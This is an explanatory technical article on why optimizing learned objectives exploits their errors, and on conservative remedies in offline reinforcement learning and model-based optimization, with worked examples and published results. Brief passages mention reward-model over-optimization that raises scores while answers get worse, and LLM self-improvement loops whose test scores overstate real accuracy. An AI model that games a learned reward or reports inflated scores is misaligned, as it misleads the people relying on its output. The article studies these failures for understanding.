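# Conservatism in offline reinforcement learning and model-based optimization

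## How optimizing a learned objective exploits its errors

Offline reinforcement learning and offline model-based optimization are branches of machine learning that choose actions or designs using only existing data, without trying a choice and seeing its result. A hospital, for instance, has records of past treatments but cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients. A laboratory that designs proteins may have measurements of thousands of molecules but only enough money to make a few more. The usual method in both fields is to fit a model to the data and then search for the choice that the model scores highest. This search tends to find a choice that the model overrates. *Conservatism* refers to methods that restrain the search where data are sparse.

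The standard recipe is short, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, give it in its simplest form. A dataset contains $N$ designs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each with a measured result $y_i$. Engineers train a neural network $f_\phi$ to make the average squared gap between its predictions and the measured results as small as possible. Then they take a starting design and move it, step after step, in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest:

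$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f_\phi(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The design they reach after the last step is the answer. Nothing in this second stage refers to the true result. The network stands in for it as a *learned objective*, a model fitted to data that scores choices in place of the true goal. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers in place of human judges, plays the same part, and hard optimization against one can make answers worse while their scores keep rising.

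### The optimizer's curse

Part of the problem would exist even if every estimate were unbiased, meaning right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest unbiased estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate. An option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be positive, so its estimate tends to be too high.

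Suppose 1,000 options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 3.2, all of which is error. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. It averages 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten, according to a table by Smith and Winkler reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). For a million options, it would be only about 4.9.

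The proof takes three lines. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then $\tilde v_{i^*} \ge \tilde v_{i'}$ and $v_{i^*} \le v_{i'}$, so

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best does not depend on them. The left-hand side, the winner's overestimate, therefore averages at least zero.

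Overestimation is greatest when the options have equal value, because the choice among them then depends only on estimation error. The average overestimate is 0.85 for three options of equal value, 0.54 when they are worth −1, 0 and 1, and 0.07 when they are worth −3, 0 and 3. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007). The original paper reported 0.22 and 0.00 for the two unequal cases because of a mistake in the simulation, so it understated the curse.

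Now suppose the true values of the 1,000 options vary as well, also with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the highest averages about 4.6. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences and half from error, so on average half of the winner's lead is real, and its true value averages about 2.3. In general, the real share of the lead equals $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $e$ that of the errors. Hu and Tang (2026) derive this rule for a setting of this kind in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, which studies language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scores better on a small test set. In loops that reused a 16-item test set, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256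 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A true value of 2.3 is still far better than the zero that a random pick would average. The optimizer overestimates the value of its choice in this example, but the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and searching over more options raises the winner's true value along with its estimate. The optimizer can choose badly when some options have much larger errors than others. Suppose the true values stay the same, but 900 of the options have errors with a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the other 100 have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The best-looking of the 900 has an estimate of about 3.2 and a true value almost as high. The best-looking of the 100 has an estimate of about 7.9 and a true value of about 0.8. The optimizer almost always takes the badly measured option and gets about a quarter of the value it could have had.

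A learned model's errors are uneven in this way. They are small for inputs that resemble the training data and can be very large for inputs that do not, which are called *out-of-distribution*. In a design space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every possible input is out-of-distribution, so the badly measured group is now the majority. The errors are also not independent, as the arithmetic above assumed. Smith and Winkler pointed out that shared errors shrink the curse if they raise or lower all options together. But a network's errors are shared mostly between similar inputs, so it can overrate a whole region, and an optimizer that follows the gradient then enters that region and stays there.

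Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before ranking the options, the analyst pulls each estimate towards a prior guess, keeping only the share of it that is likely to be real. In the example with equal errors, that share is 0.5, which turns 4.6 into the correct 2.3 and doesn't change the ranking. With uneven errors the ranking changes, because the well-measured options keep 99% of their estimates and the others keep 10%. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated the choice between 30 charities, half of which had errors four times as large as the rest. Taking the highest raw estimate meant choosing from the noisy half 93% of the time, and ignoring that half saved nearly twice as many lives. The shrinkage formula did better still. But titotal adds that the formula needs the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors, and nobody observes either. The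 problem is worse for a neural network, because the data don't determine the size of its error on an input unlike any they contain.

### Why held-out accuracy gives no protection

Engineers normally test a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. This measures the model's average error on inputs like those in the dataset, whereas an optimizer looks for inputs with the highest predicted scores. Suppose a model scores 999 of every 1,000 designs correctly and greatly overestimates the other one. Its held-out accuracy is 99.9%, but the optimizer selects the overestimated design.

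*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines how far this can go in practice. It reviews 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. In all but two, the reported gain was calculated using a model fitted to historical data. The papers that defended this argued that the model was accurate and stable on held-out data, that the historical decisions had been random, that the model was flexible enough to fit the truth, or that they had used one half of the data to choose the policy and the other half to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example that meets all of these conditions and in which the false gain can still be arbitrarily large.

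Several countries use algorithms to match refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, and published estimates put the resulting gain in employment at 22% to 75%. The three researchers also built a synthetic dataset that closely resembles the real one, except that no assignment can beat a random one. On this dataset, a published matching algorithm, judged by its own model, still showed a gain of about 60%, so the earlier estimates could not be used to distinguish a real gain from none. The real programmes can still be useful, and one of the teams whose work the researchers criticized later established gains with a method that does not rely on a model of outcomes.

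Splitting the data fails because it removes only the random noise that the two halves do not share, and leaves any bias common to both models. Most flexible models have such a bias by design, because engineers pull their predictions towards zero where records are few to keep them from fitting noise. This is cautious where the true values are positive, but it overestimates options whose true values are below zero, so a default prediction protects against an optimizer only if it lies below the true value.

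### States, actions and the value of a choice

Reinforcement learning, unlike the problems discussed so far, involves a sequence of choices, where an action now affects what is possible later. A *state* describes the situation, an *action* is what the system does in it, and a *reward* is a number that scores the immediate result. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives an action for each state. In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is a list of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The policy that produced those records is the *behaviour policy*.

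Take a cleaning robot with two states, low battery and full battery. With a low battery it can clean at once, which earns a reward of 1 and ends its day, or it can go to its charger, which earns nothing but leads to a full battery. With a full battery it can clean the whole floor, which earns 5 and ends the day. Immediate reward favours cleaning at once. To see that charging is better, one needs the *Q-function*, written $Q(s,a)$: an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a policy afterwards. Rewards that come later count for slightly less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, here 0.9. A learning program finds these values by applying the Bellman update to one recorded step after another:

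$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The value of an action is the reward $r$ it brings plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. For the robot, $Q(\text{full}, \text{clean})$ is 5, so $Q(\text{low}, \text{charge})$ becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, well above the value of 1 for cleaning at once.

Now suppose a robot with a full battery could also take the stairs, though the dataset has no record of this. The robot would fall and receive a reward of −10, but the network that represents the Q-function estimates the action's value at 20. The "max" in the update selects that estimate, and $Q(\text{low}, \text{charge})$ becomes 18. This value is wrong even though the robot has charged hundreds of times, because the update used the estimate for an action the robot has never taken. Updating one estimate with another is called *bootstrapping*, and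 on a fixed dataset it can make values diverge. Some methods instead learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state and reward, and plan inside it. They have the same problem, since the plan that looks best may pass through states where the world model is wrong.

### What fresh trials would correct

A robot that could practise would soon correct its overestimate of the stairs. The policy would send it there, it would fall, the −10 would enter the data and the estimate would drop. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the widely used tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify this correction as the reason ordinary reinforcement learning tolerates overestimates. Offline, the robot cannot try the stairs during training, so the error survives every update and the robot reaches them only once it is in use. Practice remains useful even with a large dataset. Levine and colleagues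 cite a robot arm that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 recorded attempts and still improved considerably with further practice.

How a search method should treat uncertainty also depends on whether more experiments are possible. When they are, good methods seek out uncertain designs, because even a disappointing result provides useful information. Kim and colleagues describe offline optimization as a version of this process with no rounds of experiment left. Since a surprising result can no longer guide later choices, it is sensible to stay with designs that the data already describe well.

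A lack of fresh data does more harm when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that learns by copying perfect examples and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in states like those in its data. One mistake can carry the policy into a state unlike any it has seen, where the rate $\varepsilon$ no longer applies and it may keep making mistakes until the end. The best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes over $H$ steps therefore grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If a teacher can also label the states that the policy itself reaches, the guarantee improves to $H\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from 100 mistakes, or one at every step, to a single mistake.

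Inverse probability weighting can fairly test a new policy on a fixed dataset, provided the behaviour policy was random and its probabilities are known. It counts only the recorded cases in which the new policy would have made the same choice, and gives more weight to those that were less likely to occur. It needs no model of what would have happened under other choices. But if the behaviour policy picked uniformly among ten actions at each step, a recorded sequence of 20 steps matches a given plan with a probability of one in $10^{20}$. For long sequences, the method is therefore reliable only when the new policy stays close to the behaviour policy.

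### Thin data and wrong labels

A learned objective can be wrong because the training data contain few or no examples similar to the choice being evaluated, so the model has to extrapolate. It can also be wrong when similar examples are plentiful but their labels err in a consistent direction. Most conservative methods address the lack of data and do little about wrong labels.

The commonest cautious score is a *lower confidence bound*, the estimated value minus a margin that grows with uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory measures a material $n$ times, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and an instrument that reads too high by a constant amount $b$. If the true value is $\mu$, a bound with a margin of two standard errors comes out on average at

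$$\mu + b - \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

More measurements shrink the last term but do not change $b$. Suppose material A has a true value of 5, a bias of 2 and 10,000 measurements with noise of 1, so its bound is 6.98. Material B has a true value of 6, no bias and 100 measurements with the same noise, so its bound is 5.8. The cautious rule chooses A, the worse material, and more data would not correct this. Similarly, if the people who rate a chatbot's answers regularly mistake a confident tone for a correct answer, a reward model trained on many of their ratings will learn the same mistake.

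Optimizing against an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same task, can still exploit errors that the models share. Disagreement among the models' predictions is used to measure uncertainty, in the hope that the predictions differ where the models lack data. But models trained on the same wrong labels make similar predictions, and predictions can agree even where the models lack data. Bastani and colleagues show that a model whose form is too simple can fit the historical cases very accurately and remain biased elsewhere, however much data it has. For example, several straight lines fitted to plentiful data from a nearly straight stretch of a curve will nearly coincide well beyond the data, where the curve has bent away.

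### Three ways to hold the optimizer back

There are three kinds of remedy. Value penalties leave the model unchanged and lower the scores of uncertain choices, for instance by optimizing a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate itself. Optimizing a deliberately low estimate of value is called *pessimism*. Conservative models are trained with an extra term that lowers predictions for choices unlike the data, while fitting the recorded results keeps them from falling elsewhere. Uncertainty-based rejection sets a limit beyond which the system discards the option, stops the simulated plan, or hands the decision to a trusted person. A large enough predicted gain can outweigh a penalty but not a rejection, so where the threshold is set matters more. All three remedies can also be too cautious. Levine and colleagues suspected in 2020 that excessive pessimism was one of the main things limiting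 results on the benchmarks of the time, since a method that lowers the scores of all unfamiliar choices also lowers the scores of those that would have improved on the behaviour policy.

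## Q-learning on a fixed dataset: how value estimates run away

Standard learning algorithms fail in the same way as the invented robot that overrates the stairs. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed this with pairs of agents controlling simulated robots, such as Hopper, a single leg rewarded for hopping forward. One agent in each pair practised in the simulator. The other used the same algorithm but learned only from the first agent's recorded steps, and it performed far worse.

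The algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a relative of Q-learning for actions that vary continuously, such as the torque on a joint. Because it is impossible to compare infinitely many torques, DDPG trains a second network, the policy, to output the action that the Q-function scores highest.

Fujimoto and colleagues tried three sources of data. In the *final buffer* condition, the practising agent took a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, and the offline agent then learned from the complete record. In the *concurrent* condition, both agents learned from the same record as it grew, but only the practising agent added to it. In the *imitation* condition, a fully trained agent supplied a million steps of expert behaviour.

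The offline agent did much worse than the practising agent in all three conditions. In the concurrent condition the gap appeared in every trial, although both agents had identical data. The researchers also ran the offline agent in the simulator to compare its value estimates with the true value of its policy. Its estimates were unstable or diverged in every condition, while the practising agent's stayed stable. Even with expert data, the offline agent soon switched to actions that the expert would not have taken, its estimates grew rapidly and it failed to learn the task.

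### How an overestimate spreads

Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for the underlying problem, in which the network assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs that are not in the data. When such a value is too high, bootstrapping copies it into the estimate for the previous step, and later updates carry the error further back.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call the accumulated result *bootstrapping error* and give a formula for its growth. If $e_k$ is the largest error after $k$ rounds of updates and $\delta_k$ is the largest new error in round $k$, then

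$$e_k \le \delta_k + \gamma\, e_{k-1}.$$

Suppose each round adds an error of +1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The total error is 1 after one round, 1.99 after two, 2.97 after three and about 63 after a hundred. It approaches $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, which is also the highest true value any policy could have if the robot can earn at most 1 per step. A steady error of +1 is plausible. In the earlier example with ten options, the optimizer's curse alone produces an average overestimate of 1.54, and a new error of that size in every round would add up to about 150.

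This total has a limit because the new errors stay the same size. If the errors instead grow with the estimates, the estimates can grow without limit. For example, suppose the network always rates some unseen action 5% above the best recorded one. Each round then multiplies the values by about $0.99 \times 1.05 = 1.04$, so they double about every 18 rounds.

More data of the same kind may not help. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were enormous, and a larger dataset did not close the gap. Ordinary overfitting usually shrinks with more data, but additional expert records mostly repeat the same actions and contain little information about others. They also found that a standard algorithm often did well on data from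 a random policy, which includes every action, and failed on data from a near-optimal one. The better result on worse data is good evidence for their explanation.

The problem can occur without a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a task with two states, A and B, where the only reward is 1 for pressing "right" in A. The data contain only the best behaviour, which is "right" in A, leading to B, and "left" in B, leading back to A. An older method estimates an action's value by averaging over records of that action in similar states. Because each action has only one record, the method gives it the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, "right" is valued at 5.3 and "left" at 4.7, so the method presses "right" even in B, where it earns nothing.

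### D4RL, a common set of tests

To compare remedies, researchers needed shared datasets, and *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provided what became the standard collection. Each dataset typically has about a million recorded steps and comes with a simulator for testing the finished policy. For robots such as HalfCheetah, the "random" data come from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything an agent recorded while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data equally. Other tasks include a robot hand with only 25 human demonstrations and mazes where the policy has to join parts of different recorded routes. *Minari* (2026) describes a library that now hosts 338 datasets, 31 of them from D4RL.

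D4RL puts every task on roughly the same scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah, a random policy gets a return of about −280 and the expert gets 12,135, so a policy with a return of 4,196 scores 36. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

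Fu and colleagues also set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final test, because repeated tuning in the simulator gives a method feedback that an offline user lacks. Researchers have not always followed this practice. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) removed small implementation changes from two leading methods, and scores dropped sharply on many tasks. Neither method's paper mentioned separate data for tuning.

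### Keeping the policy near recorded actions

The first remedy by Fujimoto and colleagues was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a generative model to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. A second network can adjust each proposal slightly, and the Q-function then picks the best one. BCQ imitates the data if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning if both are unlimited. When the researchers allowed larger adjustments on expert data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable, as their explanation predicts.

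They proved that a simplified version, which stores values in a table, learns a policy that does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that the data consist of complete sequences. In their experiments, the full method also learned from the data of an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. The learned policy clearly outperformed that expert.

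Kumar and colleagues objected that BCQ stays too close to the behaviour policy. Suppose that policy picks uniformly among ten actions, only one of which is good. A new policy that matches its probabilities will choose the good action a tenth of the time, although the data show which action is best. Their own method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), aims to allow any action that the behaviour policy takes reasonably often, and lets the new policy choose it every time. They proved that the average gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value eventually falls to at most

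$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right],$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of allowed policies and $\bar\delta$ is the average new error that they can select. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far these policies can stray from the recorded states, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures what is lost if the best policy is not among them. Allowing more policies raises $C$ and lowers $\alpha$, so neither the loosest nor the tightest restriction is generally best. The formula is of little use for predicting the actual loss, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the fraction in front is already 9,900.

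Fu and colleagues' scores on HalfCheetah show the same trade-off:

| Data | Imitation | SAC, offline | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 | 30.5 | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Medium | 36.1 | −4.3 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| Medium-replay | 38.4 | −2.4 | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| Medium-expert | 35.8 | 1.8 | 64.7 | 53.4 |

Unrestricted SAC was the best of the four methods on random data but scored below a random policy on medium data. BCQ did poorly on random data and well on medium data, and BEAR did reasonably well on both. On medium-replay data, neither BCQ nor BEAR did noticeably better than imitation. On medium-expert data, both scored far below 100, although half of the records came from an expert. Neither scored above 8 in the four larger mazes for a four-legged robot.

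Fujimoto and Gu then found that a much simpler restriction works well. They started from TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two Q-functions and, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains, uses the lower of the two estimates in each update to counter overestimation. To this they added an imitation term, known as behaviour cloning, and called the result TD3+BC. The policy $\pi$ maximizes the average over recorded states and actions of

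$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2.$$

The squared term penalizes the distance between the policy's action and the recorded action $a$. The weight $\lambda$ equals 2.5 divided by the average magnitude of the Q-values, so a general rise in the estimates cannot make the Q-value term outweigh the squared term.

TD3+BC scored an average of 65 across 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 40 for pure imitation and 51 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions instead of restricting the policy. TD3+BC took 39 minutes to train, while CQL took more than four hours. Most of the gain over imitation came from mediocre or mixed data. On medium data from Walker2d, a two-legged robot, TD3+BC scored 80 and imitation scored 11, but on expert data from HalfCheetah their scores were nearly equal. Without the imitation term, performance collapsed except on some of the random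 datasets.

Policies with good average scores could still be unreliable. Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy ten times. Policies trained online did about equally well every time, but for all the offline methods, including TD3+BC, the worst run was often far below the average. They suspected that small deviations still carried the robots into states the data did not cover, which restricting actions does not prevent.

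### Learning without unseen actions

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC still use value estimates for actions that may be missing from the data, and rely on those actions being close to recorded ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov et al., 2021) introduced *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which avoids such estimates during training. It replaces the maximum value over all actions with a high value among the recorded ones.

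IQL first fits a value $V(s)$ for each state to the Q-values of the actions recorded there, using the loss

$$L_\tau(u)=|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $V(s)$ is above the Q-value and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V(s)$ is the average Q-value of the recorded actions. At $\tau=0.9$, setting $V(s)$ too low is weighted nine times as heavily as setting it too high, so $V(s)$ moves towards the value of the best recorded action. If half of the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 10, $V(s)$ is 5 at $\tau=0.5$, 9 at $\tau=0.9$ and 9.9 at $\tau=0.99$.

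The algorithm then updates $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds $V(s)$. *HOFLON* (2025), a study of industrial process control, points out that none of these steps evaluates an action outside the dataset. In the cleaning robot example, the stairs would therefore never enter the calculation.

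IQL can still miss a good action that is rare in the data. If only 1% of the recorded actions are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, $V(s)$ is about 0.8 at $\tau=0.9$ and 5 at $\tau=0.99$. Raising $\tau$ further brings $V(s)$ closer to 10, but then $V(s)$ depends on a handful of records whose estimated values may be high only by chance.

### When ordinary methods work offline

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) found that a fixed dataset does not always require such restrictions. They trained DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, on 60 Atari video games and saved each agent's full experience, about 50 million steps. New agents then learned from these records alone. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the fully trained original agent scores 100%, the same version of DQN reached a median of 83%.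 Changing only its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, raised this to 112%. The best method, which trained on random mixtures of several value estimates, reached 124% and beat the original agent in 49 games.

These results depended partly on testing the agents in the games, which a truly offline user could not do. Scores began to fall after too much training, and Agarwal and colleagues used these tests to choose when to stop.

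Still, the data explain much of the difference from the earlier failures. Each dataset covers an agent's whole training, from random play to competence, so it contains decisions from many policies, including bad ones. When the original agent overrated a move, it tried the move and recorded the disappointing result, so the dataset already includes many of the corrections that new trials would provide. Agents trained on a random 10% of the records roughly matched the original in most of the five games tested, but performance collapsed with 1%. Variety in the data mattered more than quality. Agents trained only on the first tenth of the record, from before the original agent played well, beat the best policy in that data in most games.

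By contrast, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested Atari agents on data from a single partly trained policy. Standard algorithms did poorly, and even methods designed for offline use did not outperform that policy.

Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the final buffer experiment on simulated robots. DDPG again did badly, but TD3 clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data and did about as well as BCQ. The choice of algorithm therefore explains part of the original failure. TD3 is itself somewhat conservative because it uses the lower of two value estimates, but this was not enough in Kumar and colleagues' tests with narrower data.

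*Coverage* means how well the data include the choices a good policy would make. Expert data have good coverage, which is why imitation and BCQ do well on them. Ordinary Q-learning also needs records of the bad choices it would otherwise overrate. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared these methods on simplified Atari games. On expert data from Breakout, DQN scored 0.01 and imitation 0.82. On replay data from Space Invaders, DQN scored 1.29 and imitation 0.62. In Breakout, replay data raised DQN's score to 0.39, but imitation still scored higher at 0.67, and BCQ scored 0.98.

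## Pessimistic value iteration: what a lower bound guarantees

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC keep a policy close to the recorded actions. Another approach lets the policy choose any action but ranks actions by lower confidence bounds, which subtract an uncertainty margin from each estimated value. Many online algorithms add this margin instead, to encourage exploration. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), Jin, Yang and Wang turned the lower-bound approach into an algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, and proved a bound on how far its policy can fall short of the best one.

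Value iteration finds the value of every state by working backwards from the end of a task. Suppose the task has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. At the last step, an action's value is its expected reward. One step earlier, it is the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, and so on back to the start. The pessimistic version estimates both quantities from the data and computes, at each step $h$,

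$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb E}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a),$$

where the hats mark estimates, $s'$ is the next state and $\Gamma_h$ is the uncertainty margin. The algorithm raises any negative score to zero and caps each score at the number of steps left, since no true value can lie outside that range. It then picks the action with the highest score and uses that score as $\hat V_h(s)$ in the calculation for the step before. A plan's score therefore falls by the sum of the margins along its route. Ten steps with a margin of 0.1 each cost it a full point.

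Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires a margin at least as large as the error. The cleaning robot's network assigned the stairs a value of 20, but their true value was −10, so the error was 30. A margin of 30 would bring the stairs down to their true value. A margin of 10 would leave them at 10, still above the 5 for cleaning the floor.

### A choice among 51 actions

The simplest test is a *bandit*, a problem with one decision and no later states. Suppose the data contain 10,000 trials of one action, whose observed and true average rewards are both 0.6. They also contain a single trial of each of fifty other actions, which return 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Typically about fifteen of those fifty trials returned 1, and the chance that none did is $0.7^{50}$, or about 2 in 100 million. A greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest observed average, therefore chooses one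 of the actions that returned 1 and gets an average reward of 0.3 instead of 0.6.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower confidence bound for any reward that lies between 0 and 1. After $n$ trials with an average of $\bar r$, the 99% bound is

$$\bar r - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}}.$$

The margin is 0.015 after 10,000 trials and 1.52 after one. The familiar action scores 0.585 and the lucky ones score −0.52, so the pessimistic rule correctly picks the familiar action. Even if every trial succeeded, an action would need at least 14 trials to score above 0.585, and an action that pays 0.3 on average would succeed 14 times in a row about once in 20 million attempts. Each of these bounds holds separately with 99% confidence. To make all 51 hold together with 99% confidence, we can replace 100 in the formula with 5,100. The scores become 0.579 and −1.07, and the choice stays the same.

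Suppose instead that the fifty actions have a true average of 0.9. Their scores are still −0.52 at best, so the pessimistic rule takes the familiar action and earns 0.6, while the greedy rule earns 0.9. More trials of the familiar action would not help. One of the better actions would need about 24 trials before its lower bound passed the familiar action's lower bound of 0.585.

If only one of the fifty actions is worth 0.9 and the rest are worth 0.3, the pessimistic rule also misses the best action. But the greedy rule chooses at random among all the actions whose single trial returned 1, so it picks the best one only 6% of the time and earns 0.34 on average, compared with 0.6 for the pessimistic rule.

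### Where a shortfall comes from

Jin and colleagues divide the gap between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ into three parts. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which the score $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ is too low, compared with the true expected reward plus the true average of $\hat V_{h+1}$ over next states. The gap equals

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s,\pi^*)-\hat Q_h(s,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimization error}},$$

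where each average $\mathbb E$ is over the situations that the named policy meets.

*Spurious correlation* measures how much the scores overrate the learned policy's actions. It is the optimizer's curse summed over a sequence of decisions. This term would average zero if the estimates were unbiased and their errors did not depend on the same data as the policy. *Intrinsic uncertainty* measures how much the scores underrate the best policy's actions. *Optimization error* can be positive only if the learned policy fails to take the highest-scoring action.

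In the 51-action example, before any clipping of negative scores, the parts are as follows:

| Rule and case | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimization error | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, others worth 0.3 | 0.700 | 0 | −0.400 | 0.300 |
| Pessimistic, others worth 0.3 | −0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, others worth 0.9 | −0.015 | 1.417 | −1.102 | 0.300 |

Pessimism removes the spurious correlation. If the margin is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, no score is too high, so this part cannot be positive. In exchange, a score can be too low by up to twice the margin, because the estimate may already have been low before the subtraction. This gives the main guarantee:

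$$\text{shortfall} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The limit on the loss depends only on the margins along the best policy's route. In a bandit, the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. The best action's lower bound is at most two margins below its true value, so the loss is at most two of the best action's margins. In the original example, this limits the loss to 0.03. When the other actions are worth 0.9, the limit is 3.03, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

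No algorithm can remove the intrinsic uncertainty, because different environments can produce the same data. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 and the data contain no trial of an alternative, which might give 1 or 0. If a rule takes the alternative with probability $p$, its expected reward falls short of the better action's by $0.5(1-p)$ if the alternative gives 1 and by $0.5p$ if it gives 0. Whatever $p$ is, one of these shortfalls is at least 0.25.

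A coin toss achieves this minimum, but the pessimistic rule does not, because it always takes the familiar action and so loses 0.5 if the alternative has a reward of 1. Pessimism maximizes the guaranteed reward, here 0.5, rather than minimizing the worst possible loss compared with the best action. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a similar example in which randomizing between two actions halves the worst loss.

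### The result for linear problems

Jin and colleagues worked out the margin in full for linear problems. In these, a known list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(s,a)$, describes each state and action, and the expected reward and the probabilities of the next states are linear functions of the features. The algorithm estimates values by linear regression on $K$ recorded sequences, with the margin

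$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=\lambda I+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)\,\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)^\top.$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ adds up the features recorded at step $h$, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps it invertible. The margin is small for actions whose features resemble many recorded ones. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the margin becomes $\beta/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of records of that pair, so it shrinks with the square root of $N$, as Hoeffding's margin does. The multiplier $\beta$ is proportional to $dH$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

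They then proved that for any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its expected shortfall is at least a constant fraction of the sum of the same square roots along the best route. Pessimistic value iteration is therefore *minimax optimal* up to the factor $\beta$, meaning that no algorithm can improve on its worst case, by this measure, by more than a constant multiple of $\beta$. But $\beta$ can be large, since $dH$ is already 200 with 10 features and 20 steps.

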